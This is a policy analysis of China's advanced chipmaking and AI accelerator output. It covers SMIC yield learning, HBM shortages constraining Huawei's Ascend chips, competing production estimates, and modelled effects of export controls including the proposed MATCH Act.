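Fabs raise yield by finding faults, correcting them and running more wafers. A simple model of yield learning assumes that the defect density falls by the same proportion each time the total number of wafers doubles:

D = D₀ × (n / n₀)⁻ᵇ,

where n is the number of wafers processed so far and D₀ is the density after the first n₀. If each doubling removes 20% of the defects, b is 0.32, and the fab has to process 8.6 times as many wafers to halve the density.

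Suppose a fab has processed 240,000 wafers and reached 0.2 defects per cm². It needs to process about 1.8 million more wafers to reach 0.1, which would raise the yield of a 6.6 cm² chip from 27% to 52%. How long this takes depends heavily on the fab's volume. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), relaying a Nikkei report, puts China's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers a month and the target at 100,000. Patel and Kourabi's team estimated in September 2025 that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year.

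| Wafers a month | Time to halve the defect density |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7.6 years |
| 45,000 | 3.4 years |
| 100,000 | 1.5 years |

The table uses an invented learning rate and treats all the wafers as going through one process, but it shows why expansion could affect yield as well as the number of wafers. SMIC divides its wafers among several processes, and each new process brings faults that engineers haven't seen before. TrendForce still ranked N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process with good stability and yield after N+3 had appeared. Poor inspection tools would also slow learning, regardless of wafer volume.

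SMIC has moved more slowly than TSMC, which took two years to go from 7 nm production to 5 nm. SMIC shipped its first 7 nm chips in 2022, and more than three years later N+3's density was still about 18% below Ahmad and Wagner's figure for a process on a par with TSMC's 5 nm. But TSMC used EUV at 5 nm, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of equipment.

The first 7 nm generation is a fairer comparison, because neither company used EUV for it. SMIC's N+2 arrived five years after TSMC's version. That compares dates rather than yields, and the two companies have no public yield records for the same chip over the same stage of production. If Huawei's figures describe SMIC, its defect density on large dies fell by about 43% in a year, from 0.24 to 0.14 per cm². In the model above, that would take two and a half doublings, or nearly six times as many wafers. In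 that case, SMIC either increased its volume very quickly or learned more from each wafer than the model assumes.

### Hired engineers

Hiring people who have already made the same mistakes elsewhere can shorten this process. The best-known case is Liang Mong Song, who worked at TSMC and Samsung before joining SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017. According to the AI Futures Project, Liang and the engineers who came with him made SMIC a global player. SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips within five years of his arrival.

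Liang's record suggests that a small group can carry a lot of know-how from one company to another. It isn't a clean test, because SMIC could still buy most American tools when he joined. The US restricted both tools and American staff only after much of the early work was done.

CXMT, the memory maker, also hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Patel and Kourabi's team. The toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught it parts of the manufacturing process. A fab that buys a tool therefore often gets training with it, and an export ban can take away both. CXMT's chief executive said in November 2026 that a more mature process and better yields had cut its costs, the state-run Global Times reported (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). He gave no yield figures, and high memory prices also lifted the company's results.

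The seven experts in CSET's 2021 survey ranked talent first, but they were judging what China needs to make chipmaking tools, not to run a fab. They also answered before the broad export controls of October 2022, so experts asked today might rank access to equipment higher.

### Can know-how be separated from tools?

A fab with better tools would have higher yields even with the same engineers. EUV would remove many of the extra steps that cause defects, and a steadier etch tool would leave engineers less variation to correct. Better engineers can also get more from a poor tool. Most analysts blame several causes. Patel and Kourabi's team attributed SMIC's poor yields to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large chips, but didn't estimate how much each contributed. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights put more weight on the tools. Tom's Hardware reported that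 he told readers to expect yield problems on N+3, particularly because of its tightly spaced wires and DUV multipatterning.

The ideal experiment would have TSMC's engineers work in SMIC's fab for a year without changing the equipment. Nobody has tried this, but a few real cases partly approximate it.

Intel had unrestricted access to the world's chipmaking tools when it developed its 10 nm process, which, like SMIC's, relied on multipatterning without EUV. It planned to start volume production in 2016 but didn't until 2019, largely because of low yields. Intel was then one of the world's most experienced chipmakers, so its delay is strong evidence that good equipment isn't enough and that dense multipatterning is hard for anyone to master.

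TSMC made its first 7 nm process work commercially with immersion scanners, so a 7 nm fab without EUV doesn't necessarily have poor yields. SMIC has the same general type of scanner, so the difference between the two companies at that node must come from experience, the other tools or support from toolmakers. TSMC had all the American inspection and etch tools it wanted, with engineers to maintain them. At 5 nm, where TSMC did use EUV, the tools probably account for much more of the difference.

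SMIC's progress over time lets us compare the same fab at different levels of experience. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company reached N+3 with equipment from before 2022 and some Chinese tools. That account can't be complete, because Chinese fabs bought many scanners in 2023 and 2024, but most of those were kinds they already used. Adding more of the same machines increases the number of wafers a fab can process but doesn't directly improve the yield of each wafer. If Huawei's yield really doubled between early 2024 and early 2025, learning was probably the main reason.

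Huawei may already have the data for a better comparison, but it has no reason to publish it. TSMC and SMIC both made dies for its Ascend 910 series, so Huawei could compare the share of each fab's dies that worked. If TSMC made its dies without EUV and the designs were nearly the same, the difference in yield would roughly measure SMIC's disadvantage in skill and non-lithography tools at 7 nm.

Yield multiplies output instead of capping it, so know-how isn't strictly a binding constraint. It still matters for full independence, because a fab would have to retune the whole process each time it replaced a foreign tool with a Chinese one. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe how Chinese fabs already prepare for this by installing a domestic tool beside a foreign one, running the same experiments on both and using the foreign tool's data to calibrate the domestic one. A complete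 ban on foreign tools would eventually leave fabs with no foreign tool to calibrate against.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may soon provide a better test of how easily one company's know-how can be transferred to another. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders. A Reuters report in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (March 2026), said that Hua Hong was preparing a 7 nm process in Shanghai. According to The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*, work began in 2025 with help from Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier, and Hua Hong planned to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

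If Hua Hong matches SMIC's yields within a year, licences and visiting engineers can transfer most of what SMIC learned, and know-how will hold back expansion less than it held back SMIC. If Hua Hong takes as long as SMIC did, each new fab will have to learn much of the process for itself. SiCarrier's involvement would make low yields harder to interpret, because either the unfamiliar Chinese tools or the people running them could be the cause.

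## What limits Chinese AI chip output in 2026 and 2027?

A shortage of HBM, the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor, probably limits Huawei's output of its most capable AI chips in 2026 and 2027. SMIC seems able to make more processors than Huawei has HBM for, unless SMIC's capacity and yield are at the low end of the published range. Subcomponents are not the limit in any of the main estimates of Chinese output for either year.

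Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of the computing power in Chinese AI chips. Huawei's Ascend accelerators usually combine two logic dies, which do the calculations, with several blocks of memory in one package. Output therefore depends on how many dies SMIC can make, how much memory Huawei can get, and how many packages work after a packaging firm joins the dies and memory.

### From wafers to accelerators

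The number of accelerators that the supply of logic allows is

accelerators = W × s × n × y × p / d,

where W is the number of advanced wafers a year, s the share that goes to AI chips, n the number of dies on a wafer, y the yield, p the share of packages that work and d the number of dies in each.

Turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend takes about eight months, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates that Tom's Hardware reported. Most accelerators finished in 2026 therefore started as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026. Capacity that SMIC adds in late 2026 will count towards 2027 output.

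| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 20,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Share for AI chips | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Wafers a year for AI chips | 48,000 | 108,000 | 243,000 |
| Dies per wafer, at 4 cm² each | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| Yield | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Working dies a year | 1.4 million | 5.1 million | 15.6 million |
| Accelerators, if 80% of packages work | 0.55 million | 2.0 million | 6.3 million |

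The low wafer figure is Nikkei's for all of China, and the high one is what Patel and Kourabi's team expected SMIC alone to reach by the end of 2025. The yields correspond to roughly 0.4, 0.28 and 0.2 defects per cm². Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. The shares of wafers going to AI chips are guesses, but the high one works out to about 20,000 wafers a month, the most that Patel and Kourabi's team thought Huawei would need.

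The high case is more than eleven times the low one, and capacity, allocation and yield contribute equally to the difference. Of the three, SMIC can change allocation fastest. Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their processors made at TSMC, so SMIC could switch wafers from phone chips to AI chips without causing a phone shortage in China.

### Counting the memory

Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by the time American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and Kourabi's team. Epoch AI estimates how many Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

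- Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight. Allowing for failed packages, these used 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000. This estimate is speculative because Epoch AI inferred the smuggling from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

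Huawei has also designed an accelerator that doesn't need HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR, which processes users' requests before a model starts to answer, probably uses a cheaper and slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. The 950DT, for training models and generating answers, needs HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
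|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The 950DT figures may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. According to a broker's note summarised in CFi.CN's *Huawei's Own HBM Doubles Its Bus Width* (2026), volume deliveries of the 950DT will come at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If none shipped until January 2027, the 2026 total would fall to about 1.2 million.

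### Which runs out first?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has enough HBM for about 750,000 accelerators in 2026. The middle case allows enough logic for two million, so HBM caps the number of accelerators that need it. The HBM shortage limits the total number of accelerators less, because Huawei can use the spare logic in 950PRs.

The margin is smaller than those two figures suggest because the 910C uses larger dies. At the middle case's defect density, Huawei would need about 57,000 wafers for its 950s and another 85,000 for 430,000 910Cs. That totals 142,000 wafers, but the middle case provides only 108,000. Logic production would then limit output unless Huawei already had the 910C dies in stock.

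Huawei probably had dies left over at the end of 2025. Patel and Kourabi's team expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. Huawei had also obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC. It shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two. Those accelerators would have used about 2.5 million dies, counting packaging losses, so the TSMC dies alone could have covered them. The leftover dies could therefore cover most or all of the 910Cs in 2026.

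In the low case, logic dies limit the total number of accelerators. Huawei could make only 550,000 from SMIC's new dies, plus whatever it could make from old stock. More HBM would let Huawei replace some 950PRs with 950DTs, but wouldn't increase the total.

Packaging is harder to assess, because the main estimates don't include a figure for its capacity. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength, with large, experienced companies such as JCET and Tongfu, but accepts that it could limit output before HBM does. Failed packages also waste HBM. If 80% of packages work, a supply of HBM that produces 430,000 910Cs would produce only about 320,000 if 60% worked.

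### Why the published figures differ so much

| Source | Year | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, US Commerce Department | 2025 | Ascend chips Huawei can make | At most 200,000 |
| Patel and Kourabi's team | 2025 | Ascend accelerators shipped | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Ascend accelerators | 800,000 |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Planned 910C accelerators | 600,000 |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Planned dies, all Ascend models | Up to 1.6 million |
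| Patel and Kourabi's team | 2026 | 910Cs possible with CXMT's HBM alone | 250,000–300,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascend accelerators, all kinds of memory | 1.5 million |

On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, gave Congress the lowest estimate, 200,000 advanced AI chips from Huawei that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* describes this figure as an upper limit. Patel and Kourabi's team rejected it as far too low.

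Stockpiled TSMC dies may explain much of the gap. If Kessler meant only accelerators with Chinese-made dies, he would have left out those Huawei built with dies from TSMC. *Moolenaar* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes the committee's chairman as saying that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea, not China. But Patel and Kourabi's team thought SMIC could make enough dies for far more than 200,000 accelerators in 2025, so they and Kessler probably also disagreed about SMIC's capacity.

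Officials have since said little publicly about the numbers. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a press report that White House officials had weighed an estimate of Huawei's capacity before approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Kessler (2026) gave no new figure in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written statement to a House committee in July.

Confusing dies with accelerators causes another large gap. The American Enterprise Institute cites a Huawei target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026, which would make at most 800,000 two-die accelerators. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* summarises a Bloomberg report that gives the same number of dies alongside 600,000 finished 910Cs. Those 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, leaving 400,000 for other models.

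Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million accelerators would require at least three million dies, nearly twice the target Bloomberg reported in September 2025. Huawei may have raised its plans since then, because smaller dies and the 950PR let it make more accelerators from the same wafers and HBM. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units in 2026.

Estimates for 2025 also differ. Bloomberg described 600,000 910Cs as about double the previous year's output, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of what Patel and Kourabi's team estimated.

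For 2026, the main difference is memory. Patel and Kourabi's team assumed that the foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and that slower memory was unsuitable for leading models, so they expected Huawei to make fewer accelerators in 2026 than in 2025. Given the 950PR, they were probably wrong about the total, although CXMT's slow progress supports their argument about HBM.

### Signs of a shortage

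Prices suggest HBM is very scarce in China. Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) puts the price of the whole card at just over $37,000, up 20–50% in two months.

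HBM is in short supply worldwide, so rising prices alone don't show that export controls are responsible. The premium Chinese buyers pay is better evidence. Reuters' sources said grey-market HBM usually costs them several times what companies outside China pay.

Stan reports that Huawei has also told some customers to find their own HBM for the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, and said that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. US rules bar both suppliers from selling HBM to China, so Huawei would have no reason to do this if it had plenty of Chinese HBM. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits what Beijing asked for in trade talks in 2025. Patel and Kourabi's team noted that Chinese officials wanted looser controls on HBM and didn't ask for access to TSMC or lithography tools. The officials may have asked for what they thought Washington was most likely to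 grant.

The 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 yuan in September, which is harder to attribute to an HBM shortage because the chip probably contains no HBM. Customers who couldn't get a 950DT may have bought the 950PR instead, or its slower memory may have become more expensive too. But a shortage of logic dies or packaging would also have raised the price.

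Huawei's statements don't settle what limits its chip output. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to *China's Nvidia? Huawei Says Its AI Chip Will Launch Early* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet SETN. Huawei also cut the largest planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts quoted by SETN blamed limited production capacity and HBM supply, but Huawei may also have chosen a smaller system because it is easier to build and run.

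### What holds back Chinese HBM?

CXMT has plenty of ordinary memory wafers for HBM, which will take up only about 9% of its DRAM capacity in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses. Turning the wafers into stacks is harder. CXMT or a packaging company must etch deep holes through each chip, fill them with metal, grind the wafer to a thickness of a few hundredths of a millimetre, then stack and connect the chips. In September 2025, CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its standard lines to HBM, according to Patel and Kourabi's team.

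Epoch AI lists the tools for stacking chips and notes whether American controls cover them. The list is for a newer bonding method, but making HBM involves many of the same steps.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling them with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | Disco, Accretech | Partly |
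| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding individual chips | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Metal filling is therefore the step where controls seem most likely to slow new production. Patel and Kourabi's team thought CXMT could still buy leading equipment from Japanese suppliers to make the connections. That view fits the list better for etching than for filling. They considered restrictions on the Korean company Hanmi's bonding machines less important, because older machines do the same job more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT had also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and was not on the Entity List in September 2025.

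Yield is probably the other main obstacle. The broker's note in CFi.CN describes Huawei's own HBM as five wafers bonded directly to one another. When whole wafers are bonded, good chips can land on bad ones. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work and faults are independent, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the stacks will have five good chips, before counting any bonding faults.

CXMT may also be in no hurry to make HBM. Ordinary DRAM is selling at high prices, and every wafer the company uses for low-yielding HBM is one it can't use for ordinary DRAM. Beijing could push CXMT to prioritize HBM, but that wouldn't raise its yields.

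### Where could subcomponents come in?

Patel and Kourabi's team came closest to counting subcomponents among the limits. They welcomed an American plan to control their export, and warned that companies such as Switzerland's VAT would be free to keep supplying China. But they considered HBM the limit on AI chip output, and expected SMIC's advanced capacity to keep growing, to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

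A shortage of spare parts for tools already in use could reduce output. In 2024, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala predicted that existing fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months" if Washington required a licence to sell or service any equipment with American content, including Japanese and Dutch tools. They didn't explain how they arrived at six months, and fabs have had two more years to stockpile parts. The United States has not imposed such a rule on its allies. If it did in January 2027 and the prediction was right, output would be largely unaffected until the middle of the year.

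Subcomponents could also delay new Chinese tools that fabs are counting on. Late parts have already held up Aishengna's immersion scanners, but SMIC doesn't yet need those for AI chips. A delay in tools for HBM would do more harm, because CXMT's expansion needs many etch, deposition and bonding machines. If a Chinese etch tool were late because it lacked a power supply, a new line could be left unfinished. But CXMT has stockpiled foreign tools and can still import some. Naura unveiled its first hybrid bonder, a machine for joining chips without solder, only in March 2026, so Chinese bonders are unlikely to matter much to output before 2028.

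Outside analysts can estimate HBM supply from company accounts, but they would probably miss an early shortage of spares because they can't see how many spare valves a fab has left. Even so, a subcomponent shortage would have to cut SMIC's output substantially before logic became scarcer than HBM, at least in the middle and high cases.

### More memory, but not more chips

The stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out in 2026, so Huawei will depend much more on CXMT in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its monthly HBM wafer starts from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. If wafer starts grow steadily, about 385,000 wafers will reach accelerators in 2027, three and a half times as many as in 2026.

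Other Chinese chip designers will want more of that supply, so Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 70%. On that assumption, Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM for about 780,000 of the smaller, 96 GB version of the 950DT in 2027, up from 240,000 in 2026.

But the 960DT has three times as much memory, 288 GB, according to ServerNews' *Huawei Ascend 960DT AI Accelerators with 288 GB of Memory* (2026). If Huawei put all its Chinese HBM into 960DTs, it could make about 260,000, hardly more than the number of 950DTs in 2026.

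Each 960DT would be twice as fast as a 950DT on paper, so the loss of computing power would be smaller. A 950DT equals about half of an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip commonly used for comparison, and a 960DT equals about one.

| HBM accelerators | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all HBM sources | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| 2027, Chinese HBM, all 950DTs | 780,000 | 400,000 |
| 2027, Chinese HBM, all 960DTs | 260,000 | 260,000 |

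Without smuggling, the computing power of Huawei's new HBM accelerators would therefore fall by between a fifth and a half in 2027. Smuggling or better HBM yields could offset some of the fall. Huawei could also use SMIC's capacity to make more 950PRs and keep total output rising, although it has announced no successor to the 950PR that doesn't use HBM.

The 960 will also use more logic silicon than the 950. SMIC will make both on its N+3 process, so Huawei must get most of the doubling in speed from extra silicon. If each accelerator needs twice as much, the middle case allows one million accelerators instead of two million. One million is still nearly four times the number that Chinese HBM could support.

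### How much is that in American chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei produces slightly less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is at most 6%. If the 950DTs are delayed until 2027, the share falls to about 3%.

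If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, China's total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's production. The percentage is lower relative to all American-designed chips, because Google and others also design their own.

Very little of this output comes from chips that use only Chinese HBM. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

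The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a lower overall estimate. Citing the institute, Feith (2026) told the US Senate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. That is 0.9–2.3% of the US total. Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s equal about 160,000 B300s when both run 4-bit calculations, the top of that range. Much of the difference between 2% and 4% may therefore come from how the two groups count the older 910Cs, and from comparing Huawei with the whole United States instead of just Nvidia.

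All these figures describe peak speed. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve less of their peak in practice. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. White House officials reportedly found that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, but it uses 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in the NVL72. Huawei therefore needs more than five times as many chips to match each Nvidia system, and it has none to spare.

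HBM greatly affects these shares. Patel and Kourabi's team calculated that if SMIC could pair all its available advanced dies with HBM, Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about four million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

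## How long could export controls slow AI chip output under each answer?

If Japan and Europe stopped selling subcomponents to Chinese toolmakers at the start of 2027, China's output of AI chips would probably not suffer until 2029. Growth in output might then run a few months to a year late. A ban on servicing immersion scanners could do damage sooner. The EUV ban will probably last longest, but it makes advanced chips more expensive without stopping their production. These estimates are rough because little public information exists on how many spare parts Chinese companies hold.

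A control starts to bite when stocks run out, and stops when substitutes arrive in quantity. Counting both from the date of the ban,

length of shortage = time to substitute − time the stocks last.

If a part takes three years to replace, a one-year stockpile leaves a two-year shortage, while a three-year stockpile prevents the shortage entirely.

### Stocks and substitutes

In the table, "est." marks a rough estimate with no published figure behind it. The lithography dates are the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

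| Candidate | Controls in late 2026 | Time before stocks run down | Chinese substitutes | Outcome hit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | US ban; most allied sales still legal | 1–2 years (est.) | 2–5 years for etch and deposition tools (est.) | Expansion |
| Immersion DUV: new scanners | Dutch licences for the better models | 5 years or more for AI processors, less for memory (est.) | 2032–2038 for large-scale use at 7 nm | Expansion |
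| Immersion DUV: servicing | ASML can still do most of it | 1–3 years (est.) | Depends on local engineers | Current output |
| EUV | Complete ban | No stock | 2037–2044 for large-scale use at 5 nm | Expansion below 7 nm |
| Metrology and inspection | US ban for advanced fabs; some allied sales | Years on existing lines, little on new ones (est.) | 1–3 years for bright-field tools, 5 or more for mask inspection (est.) | Expansion |
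| Know-how | Limits on American staff and servicing | Does not run out | SMIC's better 7 nm process came five years after TSMC's | All three, gradually |

The range for subcomponents is wide because the parts differ. Hengyunchang already mass-produces power supplies for 7–14 nm processes, so a toolmaker that needs one may only have to wait for tests. But a new pump may need years of use in a fab to prove that it lasts. If stocks last two years and substitutes become available by then, there would be no shortage, but with one year of stock and a five-year wait for substitutes, the shortage would last four years.

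A ban on new immersion scanners would take a long time to affect AI processors. Huawei would need perhaps four to eleven of China's 350 machines to meet its 2026 target, so ten times that output would need no more than 110. A ban would affect memory makers sooner because they use far more scanner time.

Servicing is more urgent, because scanners lose accuracy without it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, says ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". That is plausible if local engineers can't keep the machines accurate, but nobody has published the failure rates needed to test this claim.

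Almost nothing related to EUV is left to ban except secondhand parts and help from former ASML staff. The EUV ban could shape Chinese chipmaking into the 2040s. But Chinese fabs already make 7 nm chips without EUV, so a long delay in getting an EUV machine would not mean an equally long halt in chip production.

In measurement, Skyverse's dark-field tool went from customer tests to volume sales within about a year, so one to three years is a reasonable estimate for the bright-field tool that customers were testing in April 2026. Mask inspection will probably take much longer, since Skyverse lists no product for it.

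Export controls can't take back the know-how SMIC already has, but they can stop foreign engineers from teaching it more. They can also force fabs to switch to unfamiliar Chinese tools, and learning to adjust each one lengthens most of the other delays. For example, if a new etch tool takes three years to develop and another year to fit into a 7 nm process, substitution takes four years.

### If allied parts stopped in January 2027

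Suppose that every allied country stops selling subcomponents to Chinese toolmakers on 1 January 2027, but still sells whole tools and spare parts to Chinese fabs as before. The numbers below are assumptions, not forecasts:

- China can process 30,000 advanced wafers a month at the start of 2027, and planned to add another 1,000 to that figure every month.
- Toolmakers have enough allied parts for 12 months of planned production.
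- When those run out, Chinese parts allow them to build 40% of the planned tools in the first year, 70% in the second and all of them after that.
- Fabs replace half of the missing tools with imported ones. Each missing tool that they can't replace holds up a matching share of new capacity.
- A tool takes six months to install and qualify, and a wafer takes eight months to become a packaged accelerator.
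- AI chips get 30% of the wafers, and each of those wafers yields about 19 accelerators, as in the middle case for 2026.

The toolmakers deliver everything they had planned in 2027, and might report record sales. In January 2028 their stockpiles run out and they deliver only 40% of the planned tools. Imports replace half of the missing 60%, so fabs receive 70% of the planned tools. From July 2028, China's monthly wafer capacity grows by 700 wafers each month instead of 1,000. The first missing wafers would have become accelerators in March 2029, 26 months after the ban.

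In the second year, fabs receive 85% of the planned tools. By July 2030, when new capacity returns to the planned rate, China can process 5,400 fewer wafers a month than it would have without the ban. That shortfall equals a little over five months of planned growth. If fabs couldn't import any replacements, they would be almost 11 months behind.

| Accelerators finished in | Without the ban | Lost if imports replace half the missing tools | Lost if imports replace none |
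|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Not affected | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 3.5 million | 85,000 | 170,000 |
| 2030 | 4.3 million | 280,000 | 570,000 |
| 2031 | 5.2 million | 370,000 | 730,000 |

The total loss by the end of 2031 is about 730,000 accelerators, or 6% of what China would have made from 2029 to 2031. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Milder case | Loss by end of 2031 | Harsher case | Loss by end of 2031 |
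|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tools that imports replace | All | 0 | None | 1.47 million |
| Share of tools built with Chinese parts | 70% in the first year, then all | 290,000 | 20%, 40% and 60% in the first three years | 1.14 million |
| Stock of allied parts | 24 months | 370,000 | 6 months | 920,000 |

Imports of whole tools matter most. If Tokyo Electron can sell a fab the etch tool that Naura couldn't finish, a ban on parts mostly moves the sale from a Chinese toolmaker to a Japanese one. Beijing would have to relax its rule that half the equipment for new capacity must be Chinese, but it would have a strong reason to.

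The speed of Chinese substitution comes second. The assumed 40% could easily be too high if even one essential part has no Chinese replacement.

SMIC could also protect AI chips by making fewer phone chips. Raising the AI share of its wafers from 30% to a little over 32% would offset the whole loss in the main case. The ban would then reduce China's total output of advanced chips but not its output of AI chips.

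The scenario's most generous assumption may be that existing lines are unaffected. By July 2028 China would be able to process 48,000 wafers a month. If the ban also covered spare parts, and breakdowns stopped a ninth of that capacity, the loss would match the largest shortfall in the main case. It would happen as soon as the spares ran out rather than building up over two years.

If HBM is still scarce in 2030, Huawei would mainly lose accelerators that use slower memory, since it wouldn't have enough HBM for the missing dies anyway. But CXMT's new HBM lines also need etch and deposition tools, so delays to Chinese tools could prolong the shortage.

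### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress could create something close to this scenario, along with limits on scanners and servicing. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, was introduced on 2 April. It covers tools and their components that China doesn't make in high volume with performance close to the market leader's. It also treats Chinese toolmakers' factories much like advanced fabs, so allies would have to refuse them a very wide range of goods.

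Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and Washington could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If they didn't comply, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the United States would probably use the foreign direct product rule, and that companies that ignored it could face fines or lose access to American technology.

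The bill's definition of servicing includes repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. This part of the bill would most directly limit a fab's access to know-how, because the fab would lose its supplier's advice as well as repairs.

The Office of Representative Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* describes the sponsor's original bill, which would have restricted all fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and banned sales of immersion scanners and cryogenic etch tools anywhere in China. Cryogenic etch tools cut deep holes at very low temperatures, mostly for memory chips.

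Later in April, Freifeld reported for Reuters that a new draft of the bill had dropped many of its restrictions, including the countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. The draft still barred foreign companies from supplying SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities that can't buy American tools. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* noted that immersion scanners were now the only tools under a countrywide ban. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

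In June the sponsor offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

| | April, as introduced | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Export licences | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Servicing of advanced fabs | Licence needed; refuse | Licence needed |
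| Subcomponents | Covered if China lacks a comparable product | Similar test, with several types named for review |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

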